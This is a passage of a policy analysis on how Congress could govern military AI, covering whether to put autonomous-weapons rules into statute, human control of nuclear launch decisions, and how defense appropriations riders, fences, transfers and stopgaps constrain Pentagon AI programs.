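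The most useful lesson may be how Congress drafted section 1045. The law requires interrogators to follow the manual without copying its text into the statute. The secretary must review the manual regularly, and the Pentagon must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. Applied to autonomous weapons, the same design would make Directive 3000.09 binding by law and require 30 days' public notice before any change. Under current law, the Pentagon has up to 30 days after a change to notify the committees.

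### Whether a statute can keep up

The strongest practical objection to writing the rules into law is that legislation is slow. Congress spent more than six months on the fiscal 2027 act after the House committee first published drafts. By 2030, a testing rule written for today's drones could be a burden that protects nobody. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, nonetheless urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" into the act.

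Supporters of writing the rules into law can point out that Congress revises its defense laws every year. It expanded the annual lists of autonomous weapons only a year after creating them, while the Pentagon took a decade to revise Directive 3000.09. But the fiscal 2027 bill shows how easily a dispute over a war or a voting law can delay the whole $1.15 trillion package, so even an uncontroversial correction might have to wait.

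A sunset clause answers the objection more directly, because an outdated rule expires unless Congress renews it. But a good rule that has become inconvenient can lapse the same way. If the Senate's standard on human judgment expired in 2031, its opponents could decline to renew it, and no member would have to vote for removing people from decisions about killing. Sunsets suit reports and technical details such as test methods, but they're a poor fit for the basic duty.

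Waivers let the Pentagon depart from a rule in an emergency without repealing it, but they can become permanent if nothing requires them to end. The fiscal 2026 act left that gap open for autonomous weapons. The Senate committee wrote a better waiver clause in the fiscal 2027 bill, for a ban on Chinese-made optical fiber. Section 846 requires any waiver to be "time limited and scoped to the minimum extent necessary", and the notice to Congress must include a plan for returning to compliance. Congress has reason to monitor waivers for weapons that choose their own targets at least as closely.

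Opponents of autonomous weapons worry instead that codifying a weak standard would give it more authority. If Congress enacted "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, a secretary could field a weapon that barely involved a person and say that Congress had agreed, which would put the president in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories. The Senate's list of design requirements reduces this risk by giving the phrase some content, which the House draft does not do.

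Congress should put a few lasting duties in statute and leave the technical details to the directive. The statute could require that a person be able to stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records and give notice before changing the rules. Congress could leave testing methods to officials, who can update them in months. The Senate text already does a fair amount of this, but it also includes technical requirements that may become outdated.

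None of these provisions binds anyone until the act becomes law. After that, only a new act could remove them. Under the House draft, however, the secretary could keep rewriting the policy itself, and the six-monthly reports to Congress would stop at the end of 2032. The committees would learn of breaches mostly from the Pentagon's own reports. They would have to enforce the provisions through funding and hearings, because a court is unlikely to rule on what "appropriate" means.

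## Human control of nuclear launch

Almost no one in American politics wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Since 2022, officials and lawmakers have set out the rule that a person must make the launch decision in a Pentagon policy review, a funding bill, a presidential framework, a joint statement with China, a declaration in the fiscal 2025 defense act and a proposed ban. The scope of the rule differs slightly in each. Only the bills, none of which Congress has enacted, would clearly make it illegal to break the rule.

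### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The process leading to a launch runs roughly as follows.

1. *Warning.* Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and officers judge whether it is real.
2. *Planning and targeting.* Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, keeps a set of strike options, each with its own targets and weapons.
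3. *Decision.* The president confers with advisers, usually by phone, and picks an option or none.
4. *Execution.* The president proves their identity with a code, a command center sends out the order, and crews check that it is genuine and launch.

A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast much less, so a president might have ten minutes to choose. This makes software that can quickly sort sensor data or adjust a plan attractive. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make them.

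Human judgment also matters at the warning stage, before leaders decide whether to launch. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite alarm reporting American missiles was false.

### The rule as policy, bill and joint statement

In October 2022, Biden's Pentagon published its Nuclear Posture Review, a nuclear policy statement of the kind most recent administrations have issued. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because the promise covers "informing" the decision, it also applies to warning and planning. AI may help at any step, but a person has to take part in the critical ones. The review includes no reporting requirement or penalty, and a later administration can replace the review with its own.

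In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill to put the rule into law. It would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill did not cover warning systems. Deeks and Waxman consider a ban on spending to use such a system to be on weaker legal ground than a ban on spending to develop one. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

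A summit in Seoul in September 2024 adopted a declaration on keeping human control over "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons use. The declaration was not binding, and China did not sign it (AFP, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). On 16 November, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). The narrower wording may partly explain why China accepted the second text but not the first. Either leader could abandon the Lima understanding without a vote or formal notice. Neither could easily check the other's compliance, because inspectors would have more trouble finding software in a command bunker than counting missiles.

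### What the fiscal 2025 act declares

Biden signed the fiscal 2025 defense act five weeks after the Lima meeting. Section 1638 is titled "Sense of Congress", a label for nonbinding opinions, but according to AGORA it also establishes a U.S. policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. The safeguards include how the weapons function, how forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

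That last phrase concerns the execution step. It presupposes a presidential decision and protects the role of the people who carry it out. A system that gave the order in the president's place would surely violate the principle, but only by implication.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, describes it more generously in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping the final authorization human. Lieu and Markey, who wrote the provision according to Lieu's office, told Trump in a letter of 15 September 2026 that the United States "already requires" a human in the loop, as reported in The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). "Requires" is too strong, because the policy uses the word "should" and gives no official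 a task. The section still has some legal value. A president who handed launch decisions to software would be acting against a policy Congress had enacted, and would find it harder to claim to be in Justice Jackson's zone of twilight, where Congress has not spoken.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

| Form | What it covers | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | People in all steps critical to informing or executing the president's decision | Pentagon policy | No public withdrawal apparent, but a previous administration wrote it |
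| Markey-Lieu bill, April 2023 | Launch, and selection of targets, by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Would have barred spending | Died in January 2025 |
| Biden's framework, October 2024 | People in actions critical to the president's decision | Bound agencies, with no waiver | Rescinded by Trump in June 2026 |
| Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024 | The decision | Political commitment | No public renunciation apparent |
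| Section 1638, December 2024 | Safeguards, genuine orders, human action in execution | Policy declared in statute | In force |
| Senate committee text, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would be a ban | Not enacted |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Selection of targets; execution of a launch or detonation | Would be a ban | Not enacted |

The rule requiring human control of nuclear launch appears to remain executive policy, though its wording is now uncertain. The firmest executive version ended when Biden's framework did, and the public text of NSPM-11 contains no nuclear prohibition. The administration's published complaints about the old policy concerned other matters, so Trump probably dropped the nuclear clause only because it was in the same document as rules his officials disliked.

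Lieu and Markey's September letter asked Trump to get a commitment on nuclear launch from Xi at their upcoming summit. The summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A nuclear launch is a major military decision, so this agreement is the best recent evidence of Trump's position on human control of launch. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

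The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would turn the policy into a prohibition. The text quoted by Liang bars the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It is unclear whether the negotiated text before the U.S. House on 8 December kept the ban.

### Gillibrand's proposal on targeting

Senator Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June 2026, also covers an earlier step, the choice of targets. The U.S. Senate's text would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to execute a launch or detonation. Liang notes that the Armed Services Committee left out the targeting ban.

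The bill is less strict about AI in missile warning than in launch decisions. Its definition of high-consequence AI includes any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, so software that judged whether a radar track was a missile would probably need the senior approval the bill requires for such uses. The Pentagon could keep using AI to defend nuclear networks against hackers, because the bill exempts defensive cybersecurity from its prohibitions. The bill binds only the Pentagon, which operates the nuclear forces, but other agencies might also brief a president in a crisis.

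The targeting ban may define AI too broadly. Gillibrand borrows the definition in a 2020 statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Planners have used computers to match warheads to targets for decades. An old optimization program that recommends which missile should strike which silo might count as AI under that definition, and the Pentagon would then have to stop using it. If Gillibrand is concerned about opaque models that learn from data, the bill could name them.

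Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* argues that section 1638 should have covered every strategic decision to escalate violence in a theater of war, whether or not it involves nuclear weapons. The group accepts that AI may be able to select an appropriate target but does not think it should decide whether to start a war.

### A machine that recommends strike options

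Suppose satellites detect missiles heading for the United States. An AI system at Strategic Command uses the data to estimate which enemy forces have not yet fired. It then builds three strike options, each with targets, weapons and likely deaths, and marks the second as recommended. A general reads the options to the president over the phone. Seven minutes later the president chooses the second, and crews check the order and carry it out.

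The Lima understanding and section 1638 would both allow this, because a person decided and people executed the order. The Senate committee's ban very probably would too. A critic could argue that a system built to inform the decision is AI used "for" that decision, but this reading would also outlaw a good deal of warning software, which the committee is unlikely to have intended. The 2023 bill would not have stopped the system either, since a planning tool is not itself an autonomous weapon.

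The posture review's promise is more demanding, and whether it was kept depends on what happened before the phone call. If officers checked the warning data and worked through the options, people took part in the critical steps that informed the president. If the general only read out what was on the screen, it is hard to say that people took part in those steps.

Gillibrand's bill would probably forbid the system. It lets AI make recommendations in general, but the nuclear clause is more specific and would most likely prevail. The software picked the targets inside each package and the president chose between packages, though Pentagon lawyers would say that the president selected the targets. The clause would not apply if officers had drawn up the three options months earlier and the system only displayed them. The difficult case is a system that ranks options prepared by officers, because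 the word "selection" doesn't make clear whether the clause covers it.

None of these rules guarantees that the president can exercise judgment in seven minutes with one option already marked. The Pentagon could make this more likely by having the system present the options without a ranking, making officers state how confident they are in the warning, and rehearsing with presidents on cases where the software is wrong. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring these steps. It would give the accountable decision-maker training on how the system fails, and the information needed to understand a recommendation "to the extent technically feasible".

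### Leaving it as policy

The objection that legislation is slow also applies to nuclear procedures, and Congress would have to hold much of the discussion in secret. If an internal rule had a flaw like the one in Gillibrand's definition, Strategic Command could correct it in weeks.

Executive lawyers could argue that the Constitution leaves arrangements for the president's absence or death to the commander in chief. They could cite President Eisenhower, who in the 1950s secretly authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him. Some strategists would go further. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that shrinking warning times might require an automated system to carry out responses that a president had chosen in advance. They believed an enemy would be less tempted to strike first if killing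 the president could not prevent retaliation. A statutory ban would rule out such a system, perhaps when a president thought it necessary.

The same proposal shows why others want a statute. A false alarm could cause such a system to start the war it was meant to deter, with nobody in a position to judge the alarm false, as Petrov did. Submarines at sea already give the United States a way to retaliate after a surprise attack, and their crews receive and check the order.

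### Enacting it

The accidental loss of Biden's framework is the best practical argument for a statute, since a ban in law would have remained in force.

A law barring AI from making the launch decision would also restrict the executive less than most limits on military AI. In Shenzhen, Trump accepted the principle of human control, so the law would not take away anything he has said he wants. The president could still order a strike or refuse to, but could not hand that choice to a machine. A president could still object that even this limit interferes with command, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on anything close to it. But the dispute would be narrower than one over a rule requiring human approval for every drone strike. A law would also make an American promise to China somewhat more believable, because a later president could not repeal the law alone.

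The stronger case is for Congress to enact the committee's ban on AI launch decisions now and treat targeting separately. A flat ban on AI in nuclear targeting would need a better definition, and mandatory testing with notice to Congress might be enough. Attack warning deserves at least as much attention, because a president could freely decide to launch because of a false alarm without breaking any version of the rule that covers only the decision.

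Any president can abandon the executive versions by publishing a new policy or quietly ignoring them, but only Congress can repeal section 1638, which has no end date. An automated launch system would take years and a lot of money to build, so outsiders would most likely learn of a breach from a leak or a budget request. Courts are unlikely to enforce the current policy, but if the Senate's ban became law, officers could cite it when refusing to switch on such a system, and Congress could refuse to fund the system.

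## Spending bills and the conditions Congress attaches to money

Congress can also control military AI through the annual defense appropriations act. The 2023 proposal to deny funds for autonomous nuclear launch would have worked this way. Besides setting each program's budget, Congress can forbid a use of the money, hold it back until the Pentagon explains its plans, and limit how officials move it around afterwards. So far the spending committees have mostly used these powers to buy more AI and autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act appears to contain no rider on how the military may use AI. The few relevant clauses in the House's fiscal 2027 bill concern money and hardware, not what a weapon or model may do.

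### Cuts and additions

The president requests an amount for each program, and the appropriations committees raise, lower or refuse it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers, up from $225 million in fiscal 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who chairs a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, described the request in May 2026 and said the Pentagon was also adding AI targeting to the drones faster than the drafters of Directive 3000.09 had foreseen.

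The House bill includes $1 billion for the group and $1.4 billion for a task force that counters enemy drones, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The committee did not necessarily refuse the other $54 billion, because most of the group's money was apparently in a separate $350 billion request that Congress would handle outside the normal spending bills. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Concerned With DoD's Reconciliation Plan For Top FY '27 Priorities* reports that the Pentagon put drone production into that request.

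The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.70 billion, almost the same as the president's request of $1,072.73 billion. Within that total, the committee added about $92 billion to the request for priorities that include munitions, shipbuilding, drones and defenses against drones, so it must have cut roughly as much elsewhere. The statement's overview doesn't give separate totals for AI or autonomy. The year before, the committee recommended $217 million more than the president had requested for counter-drone systems, including some with AI-enabled targeting, according to The Cipher Brief.

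Funding cuts are a blunt way to control how the military uses AI. A committee that distrusted a particular drone could remove its funding. It would have more trouble cutting off a general-purpose chatbot's use in targeting, because the budget may have no separate line for that use.

### Riders and the words that set their reach

In a rider, the words after "none of the funds" determine which money the condition covers. The examples below come from the subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), and from the defense portion of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026).

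| Words in the rider | Money it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "by this Act" | Money from that act only | No spending "in contravention of the War Powers Resolution" (House bill) |
| "this or any other Act" | Money from other acts too, normally for that fiscal year | No moving Guantanamo detainees to the United States (House bill) |
| "this fiscal year or any prior fiscal year" | Older money that the Pentagon has not yet spent | No canceling the E-7 radar aircraft (House bill) |
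| "or any subsequent Act" | Money from future defense spending acts | No buying foreign-made flags, with some exceptions (fiscal 2026 act) |

A rider that covers only "this Act" still applies after 30 September to any of the Act's money that remains available. Research money usually stays available for two years and procurement money for three. But the rider does not cover the next year's money, so a program office that had both could pay for the forbidden activity with the newer money.

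Riders can last for decades because Congress repeats them. Committees usually start from the previous year's text, so an established rider stays in unless somebody works to remove it. The rule that the Pentagon must buy American food and clothing began as a rider in 1941, and Congress renewed it for about half a century before making it permanent. Congress has restricted transfers from Guantanamo in some form every year since 2009. A new rider on AI would lack this advantage in its first years, when a single subcommittee chair who opposed it could leave it out.

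Congress has used riders for very small matters. The fiscal 2026 act regulates where bases buy beer and wine and who makes the Navy's anchor chain. Sections 8006 to 8053 do not mention AI or autonomous weapons, and neither does the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the whole act, *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The closest provision is section 8035, which prohibits buying a foreign-made supercomputer unless the secretary certifies that national security requires it and no American manufacturer can supply the capability.

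The War Powers rider could in principle apply to autonomous weapons, but it adds no limit beyond those in the War Powers Resolution. If the administration is right that strikes with unmanned weapons fall outside the resolution's sixty-day limit, paying for them does not violate the rider either.

### Three clauses in the House bill

Section 8141 of the House bill, which covers the money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, provides that "none of these funds may be obligated or expended until 15 days after" the secretary gives the defense committees a detailed plan for spending them. Congressional staff call this a fence. The section also lets the group use research money to buy and operate drones, which are normally funded from separate accounts. A drone could therefore go from prototype to combat unit without waiting for a new appropriation.

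The plan does not have to identify which drones need the senior review under Directive 3000.09 or state whether they have passed it. Congress could require both by adding one sentence to the section. The committees would then learn about a drone's review before the group spent the money, whereas the annual lists already required can arrive many months after an approval.

Section 8151 provides $5.25 billion for computers and networks on the Pentagon's own premises, which the Pentagon can spend only after a similar plan and a 30-day wait. This hardware could help the Pentagon run models where a vendor cannot switch them off, as Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires. The section forbids spending the money on chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, "regardless of whether or not a waiver has been issued". The fiscal 2023 defense act also bans such chips, but only from December 2027, so the House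 condition would be stricter and apply sooner.

Section 8144 cuts $1 billion from the bill to reflect "savings resulting from business process modernization and the deployment of artificial intelligence". The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense* objects that the section would let Hegseth choose the cuts without consulting Congress and falsely assumes that AI will save the money. The Democrats have a point, because the section identifies no savings. It also exempts civilian employees' salaries and expenses, where office software would be most likely to produce savings.

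Fences give the committees information and time but not a veto. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has not been able to give a committee legal power to block an executive decision. Once the Pentagon delivers its plan and the waiting period ends, officials can spend the money even if every member of the committee objects. To stop the spending, the members would have to persuade both chambers to pass a new law or wait for the next spending bill.

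A condition based on test results would be stronger. Elsewhere in the House bill, section 8010 bars multiyear contracts for several new low-cost missiles until the secretary certifies that they have completed operational testing. The same wording would work for autonomous weapons and would be easier to check than a rule about human judgment, because it depends only on whether the tests were finished.

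The defense committees already get early notice of some secret weapons. Under section 8009 of both the fiscal 2026 act and the House bill, the Pentagon may not start a special access program, its most tightly restricted kind of secret project, without telling them 30 days beforehand. They could therefore hear about a secret autonomous weapon before they heard about an ordinary one, though the notice would not have to mention that the weapon was autonomous.

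### Transfers, reprogramming and the funding tables

Officials often want to move money after Congress has provided it. A *transfer* moves money from one account to another, for example from Navy procurement to Army research, and requires permission in a statute. A *reprogramming* moves money between programs within one account. The Pentagon asks the defense committees to approve large reprogrammings, mostly because of long practice rather than law.

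The fiscal 2026 act allowed $6 billion in general transfers, and the House bill would allow $3 billion. Under section 8005 of the House bill, officials may use this power only for "unforeseen military requirements" of higher priority than the original purpose, and never for an item that Congress has denied. If Congress rejected a request for AI targeting software, the Pentagon could not lawfully use section 8005 to fund it. Section 8007 blocks most transfers and reprogrammings until the Pentagon reports how much each program started the year with, unless the secretary certifies an emergency.

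The limits in section 8005 did not stop the first Trump administration from using an earlier version of the section in 2019 to move $2.5 billion toward barriers on the Mexican border. Congress had provided much less than the president wanted for a wall. The Supreme Court let the work proceed, finding that the groups suing probably had no right to enforce the section. An appeals court later held the transfers unlawful, but construction continued until President Biden stopped it in 2021.

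Congress also issues an explanatory statement with each spending act, containing tables with a row for each program and many pages of instructions. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that instructions of this kind do not legally bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the statute. Section 8006 of the House bill would make the tables bind officials "to the same extent as if the tables were included in the text". The fiscal 2026 act has a matching section.

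A table row that gives the drone group $1 billion would therefore be law, but a paragraph telling the group to keep a person supervising every drone would not. Officials usually follow the paragraphs anyway, as they do committee reports, so explanatory statements are a quick way to get a briefing on, say, how often targeting software makes mistakes, but a poor place for a rule that a future secretary might want to break.

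### Stopgaps

Congress seldom finishes the defense spending bill on time. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) describes two lapses in funding that year. The first began on 1 October 2025 and lasted 42 days. A stopgap law then funded the Pentagon until 30 January 2026, and Congress passed the full-year act on 3 February, after a second, shorter lapse. The first lapse would not have stopped every AI project, because the Pentagon still had $382.4 billion left over from earlier acts when the lapse began.

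A stopgap normally continues the previous year's funding levels and conditions, including riders. Congress never passed a regular defense spending act for fiscal 2025. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, this was the first time the military had spent an entire fiscal year under a stopgap. The conditions Congress enacted in March 2024 therefore governed that year and, through the next stopgap, most of the following four months. A rider on AI enacted with them would have lasted almost two years without another vote on its merits.

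The line items in the funding tables carried over less fully than the old prohibitions did. Congress gave the Pentagon 45 days to consult the appropriations subcommittees and submit its own program-by-program allocations for fiscal 2025. Officials therefore had more say than usual over which programs got the money, though they still had to follow the prohibitions.

Stopgaps also delay new conditions. The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). On 15 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting a committee vote. Until Congress passes a full-year act, the fence around the drone group's money has no effect. However, the November 2025 stopgap barred the Pentagon from starting new research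 programs or increasing production rates, which restrained new AI weapons more than any rider aimed at AI.

### Reconciliation

Reconciliation is a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget laws with a simple majority. In July 2025 Congress used it to give the Pentagon $156.2 billion, which officials may commit to programs until the end of fiscal 2029. The law included $145 million to develop AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems.

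Many of the usual conditions do not apply to reconciliation money. A rider on funds "made available by this Act" does not cover it, because it came from a different act. If Congress passed a rider in fiscal 2027 that denied such funds to any autonomous weapon that had not completed the senior review, the Army could keep developing the weapon with reconciliation money until 2029, unless the rider covered "this or any other Act". Writing the condition into the reconciliation law is difficult, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental.

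Senate appropriators have complained that reconciliation bypasses their usual oversight, according to War on the Rocks. They also doubt that it works well. Almost a year after Congress provided the 2025 money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, and a stopgap does not extend reconciliation funding. Section 8129 of the House bill would restore some oversight by requiring detailed spending plans and quarterly reports until the money is gone, but it would not limit what the Pentagon could buy.

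The drone group's budget may now depend on this dispute. Defense Daily reported that Senator Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who leads the Senate's work on defense spending, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill. If McConnell is right, the Pentagon will have to seek much of the $55 billion through regular spending bills, where Congress can attach riders and fences to the money.

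### The Bergdahl exchange

The best test of whether a president will obey a funding condition in a military emergency came in 2014. The Taliban had held Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier, since 2009. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2014 required the defense secretary to notify several committees at least 30 days before transferring anyone from Guantanamo. Section 8111 of that year's appropriations act denied money for any transfer that broke this rule. President Obama signed the authorization act but warned in a signing statement that the transfer restrictions could violate the separation of powers in some circumstances.

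On 31 May 2014 the administration sent five Taliban detainees from Guantanamo to Qatar in exchange for Bergdahl. It had not given the committees 30 days' notice, and notified them in writing on 2 June. Officials said that Bergdahl's life was in danger and that a leak could have ended the deal. Their lawyers argued that Congress could not have intended the notice rule to apply in such a case, and that applying it would have interfered with the president's duty to protect American troops.

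In August the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had violated section 8111. Because no money was legally available for the transfer, the Pentagon had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. The office put the cost at $988,400 at least. It did not rule on the constitutional argument.

Agencies can suspend or dismiss officials who violate the Antideficiency Act, and a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. But prosecution is up to the Justice Department, which had advised that the exchange was lawful, and nobody appears ever to have been convicted under the act. In September the House voted 249 to 163 to condemn the administration for failing to give notice. No court ruled on the breach, and no official was punished for it.

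A rider requiring 30 days' notice before troops used a new autonomous weapon could fail in the same way. A president facing an attack would have a similar argument about protecting troops, and a stronger one if the rider limited the weapon's use in combat. The violation might also be much harder to detect, because a software update that let a drone choose its own targets might never become public, whereas the prisoner exchange became public within hours.

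Yet the Guantanamo riders had a large effect outside that emergency. Obama had promised to close the prison, but Congress barred him from moving detainees to the United States, and 41 men were still there when he left office in 2017. The riders held because closing a prison takes months of contracts, construction and payments, and many officials would have had to approve spending they knew Congress had barred. Building and fielding a new class of weapon also takes many approvals, so a funding condition on development is likely to work better than one on a single decision in a crisis.

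### Money the executive will not spend

Congress can forbid spending with a rider, but sometimes a president withholds money that Congress wants spent. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for only 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. The act also restricts delays in spending. In 2019 the first Trump administration held up military aid for Ukraine, and the Government Accountability Office later found that withholding about $214 million of it had broken the law. The administration had released the money by then, and nobody was penalized.

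In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act gives Congress 45 days to consider such a request, but he made it so late in the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before then. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while the litigation continued, finding that the act probably barred private groups from suing to enforce it. The money was not for defense, but a company waiting for a Pentagon contract would face the same obstacle if it sued under the act.

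In 2025 and 2026, arguments over conditions on defense spending have mainly been about aircraft. The fiscal 2026 act added $900 million for the E-7 radar plane and barred the Pentagon from using funds to cancel the program. It also added $897 million for a new Navy fighter. The House's fiscal 2027 bill repeats the ban on canceling the E-7 and goes further on the fighter, with language that the secretary "shall obligate" money for its engineering contract. Congress evidently doubted that adding money in the funding tables would be enough.

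The same problem could affect oversight of AI. Suppose Congress gave the Pentagon's test office an extra $100 million to check autonomous weapons and a hostile secretary left it unspent. Congress could complain, and the Government Accountability Office could issue a finding or sue, but the money might expire first. A better clause would also bar the Pentagon from buying the weapons until the test office had spent the money and reported its results, which would give the secretary a reason to spend it.

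Most riders expire with the money they cover, so Congress can usually end one by leaving it out of the next act. The defense committees and the Government Accountability Office can trace spending, but they may not notice a violation that happens in software. Congress can respond to a violation by cutting the next budget, and the Justice Department can prosecute, but the Bergdahl case suggests that a determined president faces little risk from either.
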